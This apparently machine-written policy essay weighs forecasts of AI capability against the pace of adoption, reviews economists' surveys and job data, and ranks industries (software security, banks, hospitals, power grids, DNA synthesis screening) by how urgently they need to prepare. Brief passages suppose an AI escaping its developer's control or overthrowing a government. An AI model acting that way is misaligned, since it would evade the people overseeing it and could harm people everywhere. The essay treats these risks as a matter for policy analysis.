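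Whether AI invents new methods or only combines old ones matters here, because subjects where answers are hard to check may have fewer established methods to combine. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős using tools mathematicians already knew. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

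A later proof seems more inventive. It concerns two cooperating players who share entangled quantum particles, and how quickly their chance of winning many games at once falls as the number of games grows. The computer scientist Henry Yuen explained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his own 2016 paper stopped but overcomes the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

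AI also needs some judgement to find a proof that a computer can check. Lean can reject a faulty step, but it can't identify which of a hundred possible approaches deserves another million tokens. The Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis made such choices without human help. This is modest evidence that AI is acquiring research taste, which the forecasts for 2027 require. The evidence is modest because a model can abandon a bad approach to a proof with little loss, whereas an AI company that chooses the wrong large training run loses months of computing time.

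Proof checkers can also confirm correct answers that experts doubt. Few mathematicians would have guessed 9/4 for matrix multiplication. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people had probably made little progress on the Erdős conjecture because they believed it was true. If expert opinion had been the only check, reviewers might have rejected both results. In medicine or economics, an AI could be right about something important years before anyone had good reason to believe it.

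Success on checkable problems therefore predicts some success on problems that are harder to check, but with a delay. The protein designs are the best evidence that the ability transfers, because they came from general-purpose models, with some help from specialized ones. The useless evaluations METR received are evidence that it transfers poorly, because they date from the same autumn as the major proofs.

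### Where trials and manufacturing limit the pace

In some fields, AI can already produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Thousands of agents running OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and identified possible biological mechanisms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). Scientists still have to test those mechanisms. If the analysis would otherwise have taken a month and the tests take six months, AI shortens the project from seven months to six.

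Medicines face longer delays. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, approve and put into production. An AI that designed it instantly would save only a fifth of the time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however well the drug was designed.

Better ideas could still increase the number of new drugs. If AI raised the share of candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, a company could develop twice as many drugs with the same hospitals and volunteers. Each drug would still take just as long to test. To shorten the tests, researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome, and they would first have to follow patients for years to find out whether it does.

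Manufacturing also causes delays. A factory has to make a new protein or battery material in quantity and at consistent quality, and building a production line takes time even when the design is perfect. Mathematics and software largely avoid these delays. The 3-SAT method was published ten days after Claude discovered it, and other researchers had simplified the proof before the end of the month.

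## Does adoption, rather than capability, set the pace?

Even a perfect forecast of when AI will be able to do a job would not tell a planner when firms will use it for that job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the delay will usually be long. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

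### Four steps from a method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four steps, each with its own speed limits. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Step | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop better AI methods | Large language models | Scarce computing power; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
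| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliable systems; knowledge that nobody has written down; costly experiments |
| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and customs adapt | Extreme personalization | Reforms that many people have to agree on |

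Self-driving cars are their example of a slow second step. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

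Electricity spread slowly. The economist Paul David found that its benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, a change that also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI's economic effects would be gradual even if AI research became arbitrarily fast, because faster research directly shortens only the first step. They also expect that when machines take over a task, it will become cheap and people will move to tasks machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today. If so, machines may never suddenly take over most of the valuable work.

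Many readers have looked for a middle ground between this view and *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that the two views assume different causes, so mixing them risks inconsistency. They think most limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. Someone who takes a middle position and expects a transformed economy in 2035 needs a separate explanation of what removes those limits by then. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

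Benchmark results are weak evidence for or against this view. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, even though the essay had never predicted that AI would stop improving. For the same reason, this autumn's proofs in mathematics do not count against it. The relevant evidence is how much people use AI and how output and jobs change.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2026

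In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks people confuse recursive self-improvement with humanlike AI, superintelligence and AI that can transform the economy, although none of these implies the others.

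Narayanan thinks that AI already has the capabilities to transform the economy and that people will need a couple of decades to remove the obstacles to using them. If he is right, governments have to prepare for large changes even if AI stops improving tomorrow.

Reliability is one of those obstacles. His team tested agents built on models released by three leading AI companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of its tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, and someone would have to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

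In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) tested their view on the profession where AI has advanced furthest. They divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, executing it (coding and debugging) and delivering something the engineer can answer for. AI mainly speeds up execution, which Narayanan puts at only about a third of the work. If execution took no time and nothing else changed, the same engineers would complete 50% more projects, and customers would have to order that much more software to keep them all employed. Narayanan considers such growth normal, since better tools have made programmers far more productive several times before, while the number of software engineers has risen roughly 10,000-fold.

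This explains why engineers have not faced mass layoffs so far, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because AI may learn to do the deciding and delivering too. The best model already matches professionals on 41% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, many of which involve some deciding and some delivering.

The pair predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Their economic argument does not depend on this prediction. However, these results suggest that they underestimated what AI will be able to do, which matters if AI can do the work of adoption.

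### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. He has not heard a good reason why it could not. If AI lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves using that skill, then train the next model on the recordings.

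A company does not redesign its offices and procedures to hire an accountant. If an AI could read the same files as a new accountant, ask colleagues the same questions and learn from its mistakes, adopting it might take no longer than hiring a person. Unlike electric motors, which could not rearrange a factory, agents could also do some of the work of adoption themselves, such as connecting to an insurer's old computer system and writing down procedures that its staff had only explained aloud.

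Agents could not so easily license themselves to practise medicine or change the law on who is liable for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it. If the main difficulty is reforming the institutions involved, cheaper engineering would help only partly. Agents could therefore speed up adoption a great deal in some industries and hardly at all in others.

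### Has AI spread unusually fast?

Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost much more than a chatbot account, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using each.

People can also have access to a new capability without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old and predate today's coding agents.

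Revenue is a better measure of current use because business customers often pay according to how much they use. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue in July, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption. But the American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so even if all the customers were American, their spending would equal only about a third of 1% of national output. If each dollar of AI did work that used to cost ten dollars, that work would still amount to only about 3% of output. AI can therefore spread fast among its keenest users without yet changing most workplaces.

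AI hardly has to spread at all to be used in AI research, because the few companies that build the best models also do research with them, often before anyone outside has access. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If AI is on course to take over AI research in 2027, slow adoption by hospitals and banks will not delay it.

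Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better models still have to leave the laboratory before they can benefit or harm anyone. That argument holds for a new drug, which needs clinical trials whoever designed it. It applies less well to AI that could overthrow a government, as Christiano fears, because such a system could be dangerous without anyone choosing to adopt it.

### What economists expect

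Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed survey of AI's likely economic effects, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average.

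The respondents first gave the probability of each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
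- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and shortens years of research to months or days.

The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capability and that regulation or technical difficulties could delay adoption. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

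The respondents then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth. "AI experts" are the respondents from AI companies and AI policy.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
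| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are higher than the usual official and private ones of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The economists gave slow and moderate progress a combined chance of 86%, so their overall forecast mostly reflects those two cases. Forecasts for moderate progress alone fell between the overall and rapid ones. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5% and 13 years at 5.3%. Even the AI experts' figure is far below what some theoretical models allow, such as one by the economist Anton Korinek, cited by Karger and colleagues, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI while wages collapse.

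The employment forecasts concern the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Overall, respondents expected only small declines, in line with demographic trends. The experts expected the rate to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. They attributed about half of that fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI.

Karger and colleagues also estimated why the experts' long-run growth forecasts differed. Most of the disagreement was about how AI would affect the economy in each of the three scenarios, and less of it was about how likely the scenarios were.

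The middle 80% of the economists' combined forecast for 2030, for example, runs from 0.7% to 4.6% growth overall, but from 1.2% to 6.4% if AI progress is rapid. Assuming rapid progress makes the economists more optimistic about growth but less certain of it.

Cunningham (2025) had argued the opposite: economists mostly agree on how AI would affect the economy but disagree about whether highly capable AI will arrive. That may be true of the best-known theorists. Daron Acemoglu, for example, calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thought that AI could not yet do most exposed tasks reliably or that those tasks were worth little.

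The survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and its effects, but does not show that adoption will be slow. Many respondents assumed it would be, citing the history of earlier technologies. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and people willing to spend eight hours on it may have unusual views.

The survey also closed before most of this year's surprises. The best models now have time horizons of about a working week on METR's tasks. Those tasks are tidier than freelance work, but the slow scenario already looks too slow for software. That might not change the economists' growth forecasts much. If we treat their medians as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s only from 2.5% to about 2.9%.

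### Layoffs and young workers

In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring had stalled, but the reported loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to distinguish reliably from no change. Mass unemployment has not begun, though the period Amodei gave still has several years left.

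Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so the AI boom may so far have added more construction jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI.

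The layoff count could be too high or too low. Narayanan says that in every case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. But the count misses jobs that companies eliminate by not replacing people who leave.

Lost openings matter most to young people. Karger and colleagues review several studies:

| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, with limited effects on older workers |
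| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) | Young Danish workers had similar losses, but these were not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI |
| Gimbel and colleagues (2025) | The overall mix of occupations remained broadly stable |
| Davis (2026) | Employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen |

The Danish result is the main reason to doubt that AI caused the losses. If it had, firms that used AI most should have cut junior jobs most. But a firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, which would weaken the connection between adoption and hiring. The three studies from 2025 also came out before coding agents improved greatly late that year, so they mostly measure the effect of chatbots. AI may well have reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but national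 totals show little sign of it so far.

### Where adoption matters most

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits work where firms need permission to use AI, mistakes are expensive, or several organizations have to change together. AI might reach expert level in these fields in 2027 and still change little by 2035. These industries would gain more from starting slow reforms early than from forecasting AI's abilities more accurately. The view also fits GDP and total employment, because the industries that adopt AI fastest are still a small part of the economy.

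Adoption is less of a constraint where customers buy a finished product and do not care how it was made. A client can use AI instead of a freelance illustrator without reorganizing anything. Software is another exception, since programmers can change tools within months, as Karpathy did, and test the results. Criminals who use AI to find security flaws do not need a regulator's approval, though the hospitals they attack may need months to install better defences.

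Investment can come before adoption. Companies are building data centres for customers they expect to have later, so electricity suppliers and lenders have to deal with AI's effects now. If adoption takes as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, some of those data centres may not earn enough to repay their loans.

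## Which industries need preparation first

How early an industry should start preparing depends on when AI arrives, how long the industry needs to get ready, and how much damage a late start would do. The rule below combines all three. It doesn't come from a published source, and its inputs are rough.

### A rule for the order

Let F(t) be the probability that a certain AI capability has arrived by date t. An industry with lead time L that starts now will be ready at now + L, so the capability will catch it unready with probability F(now + L). Multiply this by h, the harm that each year of unreadiness would cause:

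priority = h × F(now + L)

The result also measures the risk of delay. An industry that starts preparing a week late finishes a week late, and F(now + L) is the chance that the capability is already available during that extra week.

Our early forecast is the AI Futures Project's from November, which gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The midpoint is a 50% chance within about a year. Our late forecast comes from the median LEAP expert, whose answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s, about 32 years away. The definitions differ, but both describe AI that could do most professional work. If we assume that each year brings the same chance of arrival until the AI arrives, the chance that it arrives within L years is F(now + L) = 1 − 2^(−L/m), where m is the number of years to the 50% date.

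| Forecast | Chance of being unready, one-year lead time | Chance of being unready, five-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Early (m = 1) | 50% | 97% |
| Late (m = 32) | 2% | 10% |

The five-year industry is about twice as likely as the one-year industry to be unready under the early forecast, and about five times as likely under the late one. If unreadiness would do equal harm in both industries, the five-year industry should therefore start first under either forecast. The one-year industry should start first under both only if its yearly harm is more than about five times as great. If its yearly harm is three times as great, it should start first under the early forecast but second under the late one.

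People whose forecasts of AI's arrival differ by decades can therefore often agree on which industry should prepare first. They will still disagree about how much to spend, since the early forecast makes preparation roughly 10 to 20 times as urgent.

The rule assumes that harm builds up while an industry is unready. If all the harm came at the moment of arrival, a five-year project would almost certainly finish too late to prevent it under the early forecast. Starting the project a year later would raise the chance of missing the arrival date by less than two percentage points, compared with 25 points for a one-year project. An industry facing such a long project needs a quick substitute, such as disconnecting an old machine from the internet until it can replace the machine.

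### Software and AI development

AI changed software work first. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said coding tools saved the bank, which has 18,000 developers, the work of about 2,000 people, according to The Stack's *Bank of America CEO says AI "saves" 2,000 coding jobs*. AI also finds security flaws much faster than before. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to a preview of its Mythos model so they could search important software before attackers did. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

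Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, the serious flaws had reached these stages:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts checked it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
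| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked for reports immediately. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but it also said maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

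The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he criticized Anthropic for withholding the details and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right about the other models, software companies have less time to prepare, because attackers could already use those models.

A company that maintains its own code can probably prepare within a year. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects will need longer unless someone pays for more maintainers. Their flaws matter to everyone whose products contain the code. Anthropic has begun working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort through reports.

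If AI takes over their research in 2027, AI developers will also need ways to check work that their own staff may no longer fully understand. The AI Futures Project thinks developers are not on track to align an AI that capable. Nobody knows how long this would take to solve, because nobody knows which methods would work. If the early forecast is right, solving it is the most urgent preparation in any industry, because an AI that escaped its developer's control could harm people everywhere.

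### Banks, power companies and hospitals

AI can already hack well enough to endanger operators of essential services. In May 2026 the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the country's financial regulator, the FCA, said jointly that the best AI models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. F is therefore close to 1 under every forecast, and a bank cannot postpone its defences even if it doubts that AGI is near.

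Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

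Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that by the end of June the bank had brought in about 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own technical staff repair flaws that AI had found. Moynihan said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in one quarter. But Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that this total included work on the bank's controls against money laundering, so the cost of the repairs alone is unknown.

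More staff can speed up only some of the work of fixing software flaws. A bank has to confirm that a flaw is real, test the patch and install it without stopping payments. The FCA asked firms in September to find out which of these steps would hold them up, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site. Firms also told the FCA that AI can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. A bank that fixes flaws strictly in order of severity could therefore remain open to such an attack.

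Power companies often cannot patch their equipment when they want to, because it has to keep running. *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reported that in 2025 the median time from the announcement of a flaw to a public method of exploiting it was 24 days. If a power station can patch a control system only during its annual shutdown, a flaw announced on a random date would stay unpatched for six months on average, over seven times as long. Power Magazine noted that some of these control systems are decades old. Replacing them could easily take five years.

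Hospitals have a similar problem with old medical devices. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, the healthcare industry's group for sharing security information, said hospitals would need plans for taking devices offline to patch them, according to the group's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* forecast that unrestricted AI tools for finding flaws would spread online by mid-to-late 2026. A hospital that is still replacing its old devices at that point has to be able to treat patients while its computers are down. The security chief of Corewell Health, a hospital group in Michigan, said its strategy was to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

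The US government has started to help operators that cannot hire large numbers of contractors. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools. The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to S&P Global (2026). The Department of Energy also funds security assessments that an association of public power companies offers its members. In June, Anthropic expanded its early-access programme to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to the security company Aviatrix.

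Gold Eagle can only pass on flaws that companies report to it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Gold Eagle also cannot install a patch in a hospital that has no staff to do the work.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is weak evidence about AI hacking. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. After investigating, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the lesson for banks is to limit what their own AI agents can access, because faster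 patching might not have prevented the theft.

### Customer service, marketing, design and junior office work

Goldman Sachs believes AI is holding down employment in customer service, marketing and graphic design. Clients in these fields can often easily replace a freelancer with AI, but whole office jobs are harder to replace. In October 2025, large American banks expected savings from AI but had not cut many jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *BofA’s Four-Employee Decline Suggests Bankers’ Jobs Safe So Far* (2025). Bank of America had about 213,000 employees, only four fewer than three months before. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so this evidence mainly shows how slowly banks responded to earlier AI.

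If these industries are unprepared, customers may get wrong answers from an AI and find nobody who can correct them. Young workers may lose the jobs in which people learn a profession, which can also hurt employers. If an accountant needs five years to become a reliable senior reviewer, a firm that stops hiring juniors in 2027 will have too few reviewers in 2032. The shortage would not matter if AI could do the reviewing by then, but a firm that wrongly expected this could not train replacements quickly.

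How early an industry needs to start preparing depends on the problem. A company needs only a few months' notice to keep a telephone line staffed by people. Redesigning junior jobs so that people still learn from them probably takes about two years, because a firm has to try a new arrangement and see whether its trainees improve. For example, a firm could have juniors check an agent's work and do some of the same tasks themselves.

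Other employers have less reason to prepare urgently than hospitals. A company that automates its help desk too early can usually hire people again, but its former staff don't recover the income they lost in the meantime.

### Life-science research and DNA synthesis

The knowledge of biology that lets AI models help design proteins could also help someone make a dangerous virus. In 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its models as having "high" biological and chemical capability under its own safety framework. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies or make it on their own machines. Screening these orders and customers is one of the few ways to stop a dangerous design from becoming a real organism.

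On 5 November 2026 the American government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and should be fully in force by mid-October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

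The policy has large gaps. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argued that Congress would have to extend it to people without federal funding. 王 also reported objections from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the rules for short sequences were too weak. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new DNA-making machines and applies only within the United States. The government also assigned implementation to its standards institute, NIST, without enough money.

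A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, introduced in January 2026, would go further by having the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill's text describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a wider system. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, as Hopkins (2026) discussed in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins thought foreign suppliers might also adopt screening to keep their American customers.

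Getting most suppliers to screen orders and customers will take several years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would both screen and pass the test. Sentinel Bio also wants to make it hard for criminals to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

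### Which rankings hold under both forecasts

The table applies the rule to these groups. The lead times are rough estimates based on the evidence above. The probabilities in the last two rows come from forecasts of general AI, which are only a stand-in. AI could help someone make a virus well before it can do most professional work, so the figures for DNA may be too low.

| Preparation | Lead time | Chance of being unready, early forecast | Chance of being unready, late forecast |
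|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching at software companies and banks | 1 year | Near 100% (capability already here) | Near 100% (capability already here) |
| Replacing old systems in hospitals and power companies | 5 years | Near 100% (capability already here) | Near 100% (capability already here) |
| Redesigning junior office jobs | 2 years | 75% | 4% |
| Screening most DNA orders | 4 years | 94% | 8% |

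Hospitals and power companies need preparation before office work under both forecasts, because they are already exposed to attacks and people can die when their systems fail. They also come before most banks and software companies, which face the same attacks but whose failures more often cause financial losses than deaths. A software company whose product runs in hospitals should have the same priority as the hospitals.

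DNA screening also needs preparation before office work under both forecasts, unless unprepared offices would do more expected harm each year, which seems unlikely. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. If inadequate screening added a 1% chance per year of a pandemic that deadly, it would cause an average of 70,000 deaths a year. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate.

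Whether DNA screening should come before hospitals and power depends on the forecast. Under the early forecast, screening should come first if, once the capability exists, inadequate screening would do slightly more expected harm per year than unprepared hospitals and power systems. Under the late forecast, it would have to do about 12 times as much harm, because there is only an 8% chance that AI arrives before the work is finished. The two efforts rarely need the same experts, so governments can start both at once.

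### Why rankings by jobs look different

A ranking by job exposure would put office work near the top and DNA companies near the bottom. GDPval measures whether AI can do professional tasks on a computer, while the Anthropic Economic Index measures what people use Claude for. In the index's first report, from February 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 37% of conversations, although only about 3% of American workers work in that field.

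The ranking changes again if it includes how easily people could find other work. A January 2026 Brookings analysis by Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre and colleagues combined exposure to AI with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. About 37 million Americans worked in the most exposed quarter of jobs, but most were relatively well placed to adapt. About 6 million were both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs. Programmers and office clerks therefore both rank high by exposure, but clerks rank higher by need for help.

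These measures cover how AI affects the people in an industry, so they miss the danger to others, which depends on what happens outside the industry. A company that sells synthetic DNA may have too few employees to matter much to national employment, but a single bad order could harm millions of people. A hospital's nurses may do little work that AI can take over, yet criminals can use AI to shut down the hospital's computers even if the hospital uses no AI itself.

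The choice of ranking also affects who has to act. A firm that cuts too many junior jobs may later run short of experienced staff, so it has some reason of its own to keep training juniors. A DNA company would suffer almost none of the harm from a pandemic, and screening may lose it customers to cheaper rivals that do not screen. DNA screening therefore probably needs a law.

### The case against preparing early

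Waiting to spend money on AI defences keeps it available for other uses and often brings better information. Suppose an industry plans a five-year project that costs $100 million. Waiting a year saves $5 million in interest and gives the industry a 10% chance of learning that it chose the wrong project, which would save the whole $100 million. On average, waiting saves $15 million. Under the late forecast, the industry has a 10% chance of being unready, so starting now is worthwhile only if each year of unreadiness would cost more than about $150 million. Under the early forecast, the threshold is about $15 million.

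Preparing for the wrong change can be worse than doing nothing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years. A hospital system that followed this advice would have had fewer radiologists for years, because they take so long to train. Customer service and design firms could make the same mistake by reorganizing around an AI capability that turns out to be unreliable.

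Hurried security work can also cause the failures it is meant to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. The FCA asked firms whether they could speed up repairs without making their systems unstable. A power company that skips testing to install patches faster might cause more blackouts than it prevents.

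Laws are harder to correct than budgets. A law that requires current screening methods may protect poorly against later techniques, and suppliers that have paid to comply may oppose changing it. Hopkins warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, and wanted screening rules that could adapt as the technology changes. One of her recommendations was to use NIST's benchmarks, which test what a screening system can do. Such a standard can become stricter without a new law each time.

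These objections are strongest for office work, where AI's capability is still uncertain and many mistakes can be reversed, and much weaker for measures that would help even if AI stopped improving. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-step login and thorough logs, which already protect companies against ordinary hackers. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would save lives in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. Governments and companies can start on these measures without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

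## Which economic institutions need preparation first

Economic institutions often take longer to prepare than industries do, because changing them usually requires a new law. This section covers five of them, mostly in the United States: unemployment insurance, taxation, labour statistics, financial supervision and competition law.

### Unemployment insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance is designed for workers who will soon find a job similar to the one they lost. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and only to people who have recently earned wages. If agents took over bookkeeping, a bookkeeper might need years to enter another profession, and a graduate whom no firm had hired would usually get nothing. Benefits also replace little of a good salary. The average payment in 2024 was about $450 a week, less than 30% of what an accountant on $80,000 a year earns.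 A Brookings overview includes proposals to raise benefits for white-collar workers.

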